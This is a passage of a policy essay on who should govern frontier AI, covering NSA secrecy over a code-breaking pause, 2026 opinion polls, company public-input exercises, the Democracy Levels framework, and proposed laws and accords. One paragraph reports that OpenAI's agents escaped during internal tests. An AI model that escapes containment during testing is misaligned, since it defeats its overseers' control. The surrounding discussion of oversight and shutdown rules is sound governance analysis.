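The pause was not paternalistic, since it restrained researchers to protect everybody who relies on encryption. The secrecy might have been, because withholding information that people have a right to can be paternalistic. VandeHei describes officials and companies struggling to warn people without causing panic. Withholding information to keep people calm for their own sake would be paternalistic, but the main reason here was probably to keep a method of attack from thieves, which is not.

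The decision was plainly technocratic, however. A few mathematicians and intelligence officers understood the danger, decided how to respond, and told some outsiders before others. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his firm had received a briefing but could not share all the details.

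Sam Altman, who runs one of the companies that the NSA asked to stop, defended the agency's authority. He told a podcast on 6 December, in remarks also carried by The Jerusalem Post, that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to claim the power to decide who learns of such work and when. That view is reasonable for military secrets, but harder to accept when the agency also breaks codes. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering rules under which it would get a first look at any significant finding, researchers would need security clearances, and companies would limit what paying customers could discover about weak codes. An agency that learned of a weakness before anyone else could warn the public or keep quiet and read other people's messages, and it probably should not make that choice alone.

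Almost nobody was in a position to contest the pause. The companies could perhaps have refused, but the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic and placed export controls on two of its models, so the companies were under some pressure to agree. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them complied. University cryptographers could not object because they had not heard about the pause. Courts may have had nothing to review, because a company that agrees to a request has received no order. Anthropic was in some ways better off when the Pentagon attacked it openly, because it could sue.

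### Models that officials rejected

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or their developers, or give reasons for the decisions.

His account is a single report with no named sources, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the voluntary scheme in the president's order of 2 June. A developer that withdraws a model because officials dislike it is following their wishes even though they have made no formal rule for it to break.

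VandeHei approves of the NSA's involvement. He calls it "smart, proactive thinking" and says that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models for dangers. He may be right on both counts, and the rejected models may have been very dangerous. But the public knows much less about them than about Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that it was withholding that model, described what it could do and published its test results. Critics could therefore argue that the company was being too cautious or too self-serving, which they cannot do for a model they do not know exists.

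### Presidents and publics

These decisions became somewhat more democratic by the standard of authorisation when officials took them over from companies, though that may not be enough to make them democratic. Voters elected Trump, he appointed Hegseth, and the NSA answers to both.

Voters can control officials through elections only if they know roughly what the officials are doing. Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. If Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic's pause had begun by then, but the press did not report it until a month after the election. Voters therefore could not reward or punish candidates for their positions on the pause, and candidates could not debate whether the NSA should turn down unreleased models.

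A president is only one part of a democratic government. Legislatures pass laws in public after hearing from people who disagree, and courts make officials give reasons. In the Pentagon case, the administration first acted through a social media post, and it had to produce a legal basis and some evidence only because Anthropic sued. The administration lost in one court and won in another, and the public could read the courts' reasons. The NSA has not yet had to explain its request publicly, although far more people depend on encryption than on which chatbot the Pentagon uses.

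Executive control of AI is not the same as democratic control. An elected president has more right than Anthropic to decide which models people may use. But if the president decides in secret, on the advice of an intelligence agency, the people affected may have no more say than they had when Anthropic decided.

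## What the public says when asked, and whether the answer binds anyone

Pollsters asked Americans a great deal about AI in 2026, and some developers have invited members of the public to help write the rules for their models. The answers give a fair idea of what people want, but cases in which a developer had to act on them are much harder to find. Institutions also make some decisions without asking the public, as the NSA did on whether to pause research on breaking codes and Anthropic did on who should get Mythos.

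### A public more cautious than the developers

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026. It found that 86% supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development down, and 9% opposed it. Respondents also chose among four statements about what American AI companies should do. 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down.

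Other pollsters got similar answers that autumn. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Because the pause included data centres, some of its supporters may have been concerned mainly about their electricity bills.

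People also support specific powers over the release of AI systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, published in July 2026, reports results for 1,690 adults. Of these, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% thought the federal government should have the authority to block a risky system.

On these figures, the more common grievance would be that developers and officials permit more than most people would choose. Technocratic paternalism usually brings to mind the opposite grievance, that experts stop people from doing what they want. Excessive permission is also harder to escape, because switching chatbots or giving them up doesn't change the pace of AI development.

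The figures also weaken the claim that slowing AI would be paternalistic towards the public as a whole. That claim holds only if almost everyone exposed to the risk accepts that risk, and 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Most were therefore asking for protection from other people, which even Mill would have allowed the state to provide.

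Developers cannot easily dismiss this caution as ignorance, since several of their chief executives backed a slowdown in the same month. Some of the pressure for speed came from an elected president. Austin recounts that Trump threatened the companies with the government's criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow development. Then, on 29 September, he announced an agreement, "morally binding" in a phrase Austin quotes, under which the industry would police itself. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), the executives promised voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments. Quinnipiac's results, published the next day, showed that 86% of adults wanted a requirement.

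People still want experts to have a say. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked American adults who should determine how expert-level and superhuman AI develop. The top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by the companies developing AI. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans would give science 57% of the focus in policy debates and the public's values 42%. Someone who agrees with Dahl that the hardest choices about risk are moral might give values a larger share, but respondents evidently did not think science could settle everything.

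Respondents distrusted the people currently in charge much more than they distrusted expertise. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight found that 43% thought regulations drafted by the industry mainly served the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protected the public. Labow reports that 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, a larger share than trusted either party.

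A body that belongs to no company and no party would fit these answers best. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Distrusted politicians would still have to create the agency and appoint its leaders. Voters may also agree less than the 74% suggests, because Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that a December 2025 Fox News poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

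### What a poll question leaves out

Quinnipiac's question was better than most because it mentioned a trade-off, but its wording, "even if it slows down AI development", didn't specify how long the delay would be. A respondent might accept a three-month delay but reject a ten-year one, or change their mind on hearing that a cancer treatment would arrive later. In the same poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal points out that these results don't show how respondents would rank safety against competition with China.

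The Fox News poll did ask registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose careful development. This is stronger evidence that people would give something up for safety, but it does not show how far behind China they would be willing to fall.

Small changes in wording can also matter. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed that summer favoured a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Another 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure. The question began by stating that "some experts" had proposed the pause, but did not mention that other experts opposed it. A commenter on *New survey*, a 2023 post about a YouGov poll, objected to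 a similar omission in a question that mentioned 1,000 technology leaders who had signed a letter in favour of a pause.

The answer options probably matter even more. When people can only say yes or no to a pause, about two-thirds say yes. When Quinnipiac let respondents choose between stopping and slowing down, only 30% chose to stop. The surveys were a year apart and worded differently, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that many people who endorse a pause would settle for something milder, and that campaigners who cite the two-thirds figure as demand for a complete halt are overstating that demand.

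| Survey | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | For or against a temporary pause that "some experts" proposed | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute, adults, 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds for |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Austin in October 2026 | A pause in AI development and data centre construction | 63% for |
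| Fox News, registered voters, December 2025 (Balara) | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of China | About 8 in 10 for care |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, September 2026 (Labow) | Too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 1,202 adults, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Several of the pollsters' clients had a stake in the answers. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. A similar group, launched by the former congressional candidate Alex Bores, commissioned a survey of 1,502 registered voters in September. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters of both parties thought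 the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. That comparison favoured the public. But universities and news organisations found the same general mood, so the sponsors' interests cannot account for it.

Voters in Bores's survey ranked AI last of 13 issues by how much they cared about them. People can sincerely want a say over AI and still care more about other issues, so a politician who ignores them on AI may lose very few votes. However, Claims Journal reported that AI had become a key issue in the midterm elections, largely because of data centres and jobs. Perhaps voters care about AI mostly when it raises their electricity bills or puts them out of work.

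Some respondents know little about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 22% said they had heard, read or seen little or nothing about it. Even well-informed people may mean different things when they endorse "independent safety standards". One might imagine a government inspector who could stop a release, and another a private laboratory hired by the developer, but a poll would record both answers as support. Their answers also don't show how much danger they think a standard should allow, for example whether OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties is too high.

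A survey can refute a developer's claim that the public wants AI as fast as possible, but it is of little use for deciding whether to release a particular model. It also does not authorise anyone to act. Respondents answer a question that somebody else wrote, usually within a few minutes, and no official or executive has to respond to the results.

### Public input that companies run

Some developers have tried to get more considered answers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a deliberative process usually works. It starts with a remit, the question to decide, and a population that the decision should represent. A smaller group, usually chosen by lot, decides on the population's behalf. An outside organisation with experience of such processes often runs the process.

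Anthropic's best-known attempt to consult the public is Collective Constitutional AI, which it ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. A "constitution" here is a list of principles that the developer uses in training to steer a model's behavior. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles and evaluated one another's. Anthropic removed the duplicates, reworded the rest slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released.

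The participants' suggestions varied in quality. A model can follow an instruction to admit when it does not know something, but it is hard to see how a developer should act on a request for AI to be more convenient. This was hardly the participants' fault, since they needed more explanation of how language models work and what the principles were for. The principles also affected only one part of training. Anthropic had already decided everything else about the model, including whether to build it.

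OpenAI took a different approach the same year with Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that paid ten teams around the world to test ways of gathering public views on how AI should behave. Their methods ranged from deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey before and after learning about and discussing the subject, to exercises in which members of a community try to make a model misbehave. The programme mainly produced methods, so a team could do excellent work without changing anything about ChatGPT.

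Meta has held Community Forums on AI, which it intends to be representative of the public. The forums inform its policies and products, but Meta decides what to do with the results. Microsoft's 2026 consultation on its code of conduct was open to anyone, but people with strong opinions or a commercial interest are more likely to comment than people with little time to spare.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Who took part | What the answers affected | Binding on the company? |
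|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and its partner | A roughly representative group of Americans | A research model, and one clause for a released model | No |
| Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI | Ten teams and the people they consulted | Methods for gathering opinions | No |
| Community Forums | Meta | Groups meant to represent the public | Advice on policies and products | No |
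| Code of conduct consultation | Microsoft | Anyone who chose to comment | Whatever Microsoft decides to revise | No |

These exercises mostly asked how a model should behave once it exists, so a participant could help decide how politely a chatbot turns down a request. The surveys suggest that people disagree with developers more about how fast to build models and who should check them. The exercises largely left those subjects out, and a participant could not propose waiting six months before releasing a model.

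This is an odd choice by Ovadya and colleagues' standards. They think the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision harms or benefits third parties, when the people affected cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, and major changes to a model that many people depend on emotionally or economically. How a chatbot behaves in conversation mostly affects the people who choose to use it. Releasing a model that gives criminals a new hacking tool meets all three conditions, yet developers have kept such decisions to themselves.

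### The Democracy Levels framework

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for measuring how much of a decision an organisation has given up. They took the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where responsibility passes gradually from the driver to the car. On their scale, power passes from a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can decide without anyone's approval, to a democratic process.

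The process takes on another role at each level. The table applies the levels to an imaginary developer that must set the conditions for releasing a model that can find software flaws.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Executives set the conditions alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Executives ask a public panel for advice when they feel like it, and interpret the advice as they wish |
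| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes exact conditions, which apply unless executives amend or veto them under rules fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's conditions apply, and executives have no veto unless the conditions prove infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel must meet whenever a model of this kind is ready for release |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet, what they cover and how they work |

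L4 matters because a company that promises to obey public panels but decides when to hold them can avoid asking awkward questions. L5 closes another loophole, since whoever writes a panel's rules can limit what it may discuss.

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. A developer might be at L2 for releases and L4 for the rules on its models' behaviour. Authority can also have a time limit, so a company nervous about L3 could agree to be bound for two years.

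Ovadya and colleagues rate Collective Constitutional AI at L1 because it only informed Anthropic's decision. If Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it would reject them, the exercise could have reached L2. A binding promise to adopt the results could have taken it to L3. Neither change would have required more participants or more of their time. In this case, a more democratic process would mainly have required the company to give up discretion.

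Meta's Oversight Board gets two ratings. Its rulings on whether individual posts stay up are binding and regular, which puts them at L4. Its advice on Meta's wider policies is not binding, so that stands at L1. The board has real power over posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The Community Forums are the other way round, since Meta means them to be representative but they can only advise. (Two of the framework's authors worked in Meta's AI research laboratory, though these ratings hardly flatter the company.)

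A level measures power on paper, and Aytac's objection that the board depends on the goodwill of Meta's executives still applies. To deal with such problems, the framework also has a set of "dimensions" for judging how good a process is and how secure its power is. They fall into three groups:

- Process quality covers whether participants are representative and well informed, whether they really deliberate, whether they produce something specific enough to use, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether outsiders can follow what happened.
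- Delegation covers whether the organisation has fitted the process into its work, committed itself to the results, and made itself legally or technically unable to ignore them.
- Trust covers whether the public knows about the process, is willing to take part in it and accepts it as legitimate, and whether anyone outside monitors it.

These dimensions explain why a higher level is not always better. If participants misunderstand a model, or a rival company has secretly packed the meeting with its supporters, a binding vote commits everyone to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore suggest raising the level only once the process is good enough to justify it.

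The level also doesn't depend on how important the decision is. A company could reach L3 by giving the public a binding vote on its chatbot's name. Advice on whether to release a dangerous model is only L1, but it might well do more good. Comparisons between companies should therefore start with which decisions each has put on the scale.

### Market research or practice for democracy

Critics call company-run consultation "democracy-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. They point out that the company picks the question, the timing and the participants, and then keeps the results it likes. The results help it make a more appealing product, and the exercise makes it look open, but it still decides what to build and release as it did before. Even supporters of wider participation, such as Maas and Moreno Inglés, find much of it superficial.

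The critics have a point about the structure of L1. A soap manufacturer also gathers a representative group of people, asks what they would like and then decides for itself. Under the definition of L1, only the subject distinguishes this from a democratic exercise. Ovadya and colleagues may even strengthen the charge when they try to persuade executives to share power. They argue that using democratic processes for some critical decisions costs a company substantially less than complying with regulation after the fact, being broken up under antitrust law or losing the public's trust. An executive could read this as a reason to hold a few forums before legislators act.

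They reply that advisory exercises build the capacity for binding ones. Companies have to learn how to brief a panel and turn its conclusions into something engineers can use, and the public has to learn what such panels are for. Taking on too much at once can backfire. They would rather compare a company with its own past or its competitors than with an ideal that nobody meets. They also intend the levels to expose companies that claim to be more democratic than they are. They argue that people have historically used the gap between democratic ideals and practice to hold the powerful to account.

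There is some sense in consulting the public without being bound by the answer. Anthropic would have been unwise to bind itself in 2023 to the results of an untested method, which included a suggestion to make AI more convenient. Publishing what the public asked for also gives critics something to quote if the company does the opposite.

But if advisory exercises prepare the way for binding ones, companies should start to give the public's answers more force. When Microsoft consulted the public in September 2026, three years after Collective Constitutional AI, it kept the same freedom to use or ignore the answers. Microsoft is a different company, and new institutions often take longer than three years to mature, but developers can change their own rules much faster. Anthropic's officers and directors replaced one of the company's central safety commitments in February 2026.

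A developer could answer the charge fairly easily. It could publish in advance the grounds on which it may reject a recommendation, which is most of what L2 requires, and give its reasons whenever it rejects one. It could also ask the public at least one question whose answer might cost it money, such as whether to delay a release.

Some critics would rather leave this to governments. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial but think it insufficient. They argue that developers have more of the relevant information, can act sooner than a legislature can pass a law, and have users in many countries. Governments may also be less democratic than they appear, particularly when politicians are trying to entrench their own power. These are fair reasons to have company forums alongside law, but weak reasons to replace law with them, because a company can quickly shut down a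 forum it created.

### Voting on data centres

Some American communities voted on data centres in November 2026. A binding vote has more force than any of the companies' consultations, because residents can use it to stop a company from building near them.

When such a vote binds a local government, it rates about L3 on the Democracy Levels, because the company that wants to build cannot veto the result. It also avoids most of the difficulty of deciding who counts as the public. The people who would live beside the building, share its water supply and hear its cooling fans are mostly on the town's electoral roll already, so the town would not have to decide how much of the vote to give people elsewhere, such as a translator in Chennai.

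The votes followed a rapid rise in opposition to local data centres. Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their community in March 2026 and 72% did in September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports 61% opposition, up 12 percentage points since its survey in February and March. New York and Texas had also paused permits for large data centres.

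There is good evidence that a vote against a data centre is not a verdict on AI. Annenberg found that Americans' broader views of AI stayed about the same while opposition to local data centres climbed. When Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults in March, the reasons for opposing a local data centre were mostly practical. Electricity costs came up in 72% of answers and water use in 64%, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Some of the opposition also seems negotiable. In another poll, support for statewide moratoriums softened if AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing the damage to the local environment (Chalfant, *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, 2026).

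A company could meet all of these demands without changing anything about its models. The votes put residents in a strong position to bargain over bills, water and noise, which is what most of them seem to want. They give residents no say over what the data centre is used for. The ballot is the same whether the building will train a frontier model, answer questions for a chatbot or store holiday photographs, and approving it gives a town no more influence over the next model than rejecting it.

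Enough refusals might still slow AI down, because training and running large models takes a great deal of computing power. If many states followed New York and Texas, developers would have to build abroad, pay more or wait. That might please some of the 77% who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop, but it would be a clumsy way to get what they asked for. A shortage of computing power would hold back a hospital's diagnostic software as well as a model that can break into banks, and it would not require anyone to test either one. It might also favour the largest developers, which can outbid a university or a small competitor for the remaining capacity.

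A developer that loses a local vote can look for another site. Suppose a town in Ohio turns down a data centre and the company builds it two counties away. The residents protect their water supply and may avoid higher electricity prices. But if the company then trains a model there that helps criminals attack hospitals, the town's hospital is as exposed as any other, and nobody asked the residents about the model's release.

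## Institutions that could bind developers

The residents of that Ohio town do not vote on new medicines either. Congress requires drugs to be safe and effective, and leaves scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge whether each one meets that standard. Democracies often delegate technical decisions like this, so letting specialists decide about frontier models can also be democratic, depending on the terms of the delegation.

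Four conditions usually make delegation acceptable:

1. A statute sets the agency's goals and the limits of its power.
2. The agency publishes reasons for its decisions.
3. People whom a decision harms can challenge it in court.
4. The legislature can amend the agency's powers or revoke them.

The first condition provides the authorisation that Erman and Furendal say technology companies lack, and the third provides the contestation that Pettit wants. Published reasons make the other conditions usable, because judges and voters can hardly assess a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The power to revoke authority distinguishes delegating it from giving it up, in Dahl's sense.

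An agency could meet all four conditions and still be too weak to bind developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while doing so can still change the outcome. Under each proposal, somebody must therefore also be able to stop a release.

Delegating decisions to expert agencies has become harder in the United States. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, points out that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. An expert who judges a model too dangerous might therefore be fired for it, or lose in court to a company that reads a vague statute differently. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*,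 prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Kornbluh would keep the agency but make it harder to pressure. Congress would write specific duties and firm deadlines into the statute, along with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline, as Congress once did for hazardous waste.

The federal review that began with the president's June order meets few of the conditions. The Center for American Progress objects that Congress gave it no explicit authority. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) contrasts the NSA director's role with that of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Although the scheme is voluntary, Skadden, another law firm, was soon advising companies to consider the government's access period when planning launches (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier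 Model Security*, 2026).

In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the review's standards (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some of the secrecy is unnecessary. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Export controls on hardware already work this way, with public limits on things like processor speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues have a similar rule for records of decisions, in which a supervisor reads everything and the public reads a summary. Under their rule, officials may classify a record's contents but never its existence.

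### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump called morally binding. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and enough power for the staff who oversee those controls. They also promised outside assessments and progress reviews by an independent committee of each company's board. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce any of these promises.

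Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It is hard to see how, because a company that caught a rival skipping a test could do nothing under the accord except complain. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*), but a board that the president creates alone would still have no basis in statute.

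Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also called it a start. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, but the accord removed that obstacle, at least for a while, by giving federal approval to regular meetings about safety standards.

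Austin doubts that companies can rely on this approval. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended it, revealed that his agency was already investigating several of the signatories. The administration can therefore tolerate the coordination it likes and threaten the rest. A company might then hesitate to propose a joint delay, even if all the engineers involved wanted one. A statute defining which safety agreements are lawful would protect the companies better than the president's goodwill.

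### A self-regulator with nobody above it

The companies' more ambitious plan is a standards body. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States.

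OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing, incident reporting and auditor certification. Nobody has set out its enforcement powers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

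The planned Standards Authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) but leaves out the most important part of that model, government backing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency created by Congress, supervises FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a career. The Standards Authority would have no public supervisor, and a developer that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

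The companies would have preferred federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li's (李) Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

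Membership is also a problem, because Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though they might later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry instead that the standards will become a barrier to open-source competitors who had no part in writing them. The body could be too weak to stop its founders and still hinder other developers.

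Who funds a regulator also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose co-authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA, compares industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. Those agencies lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against industry influence by having more public governors than industry ones, although the public governors can develop conflicts of interest too. The article proposes letting developers pay for shared testing equipment but never for the process that defines "safe".

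Supporters of the Standards Authority can point out that institutions often begin modestly. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that banking supervision also started as an agreement among those it supervised, and only later became law. They suggest a middle step, a contract in which a developer lets an outsider stop a release. The three companies could do this without waiting for Congress. If each signed a contract that let the Standards Authority delay a launch for 60 days, and had to pay a large sum if it launched anyway, their rivals and the public would have some reason to believe them.

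Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us ...*, accepts that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. The record so far supports him. Kornbluh traces the industry's promises to police itself from a 2024 summit in Seoul to the White House accord, which was no more enforceable than the Seoul promise.

### What existing laws can stop

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. These laws have public authority behind them, but mostly require companies to disclose information. The European Union's AI Act goes further.

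| Law | What developers must do | What a public body can stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No release, though fines reach $1 million for a first violation |
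| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | No release |
| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models enforceable since August 2026 | Meet duties on general-purpose models and submit to evaluation | Access to the EU market, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

This section draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for the New York law, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the Illinois audits, and The Next Web for the European powers. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even the smallest of them earns more than $1 million a day, so the largest fine for a first violation would be less than a day's revenue.

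Disclosure is still worth having. A published framework gives employees something to point to when a manager ignores it, and an incident report can warn other companies before the same thing happens to them. But a report that arrives 15 days after a model has helped criminals break into a hospital's network does little to help that hospital. Lawsuits come even later. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball says the suit relies partly on a California computer fraud law. A court might award damages, and that prospect might make the next company more careful, but no judge considered the tests before they began.

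The EU's law comes closest to passing the whole test. An elected parliament and national governments adopted it, the European Commission must give reasons for its decisions, and companies can challenge those decisions in court. The law's main weakness is its limited reach. The Commission can keep a model off the European market but cannot prevent its release in California, where criminals can use it to attack a bank in Lisbon. Some lawyers also argue that the law's research exemption puts a laboratory's internal tests beyond the Commission's reach, as The Next Web reported in October. OpenAI's agents escaped during such tests. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the lawyers' argument may soon be tested.

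### Bills before Congress and a plan for California

Several American proposals would go beyond disclosure. Kornbluh describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs under which government-chosen testers would check models before release or before wide use inside the company. Who chooses the testers matters because evaluators who rely on developers for future contracts have a reason to be lenient. The bill would also make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen.

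A proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require the biggest companies to always have a reliable way to shut down their strongest models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Recommendations in an expert report commissioned by California's governor would let the state order a dangerous model shut down and have state-licensed auditors continuously monitor the largest laboratories.

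Senator Mark Kelly's framework fits the four conditions particularly well. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would have six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each requires, much as health officials grade laboratories that handle germs. The legislature would say which harms matter, such as loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, and specialists would work out how to recognise them. Dahl's argument about moral and technical competence supports roughly this division of labour, although setting the boundaries between hazard levels will still involve some moral judgement.

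None of this is close to certain. In March the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to write rules for AI, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). The Speaker of the House has called consensus "elusive". The existing federal testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the FDA spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Even a perfect statute would therefore need much more funding.

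Congress might also weaken the laws that exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a frontier developer's June blueprint, which would write the three states' laws into federal law and bar states from making their own. One national rule would be simpler for developers, but it would move the power to amend the rules from state legislatures, which have been passing AI laws, to Congress, which has not. The Beyer–Jacobs bill would avoid this by setting a minimum that states could exceed.

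### Amodei's plan and regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a laboratory that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

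The power to block training is stronger than anything in the state laws, and it applies at the right stage, since a model can do harm inside a laboratory before anyone releases it. It would also be easy to abuse. An administration that disliked a company could call its next training run risky, and the company would struggle to disprove this because the model would not exist yet. The plan therefore needs a statutory definition of risk and quick access to a judge more than the milder proposals do.

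David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture happens when an industry controls the body meant to regulate it. The worry is reasonable, because audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that a company as large as Anthropic can pay more easily than a newcomer. The government would also have to recruit many of its specialists from the laboratories, or from people who hope to work there. Steele, who favours more regulation, also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies.

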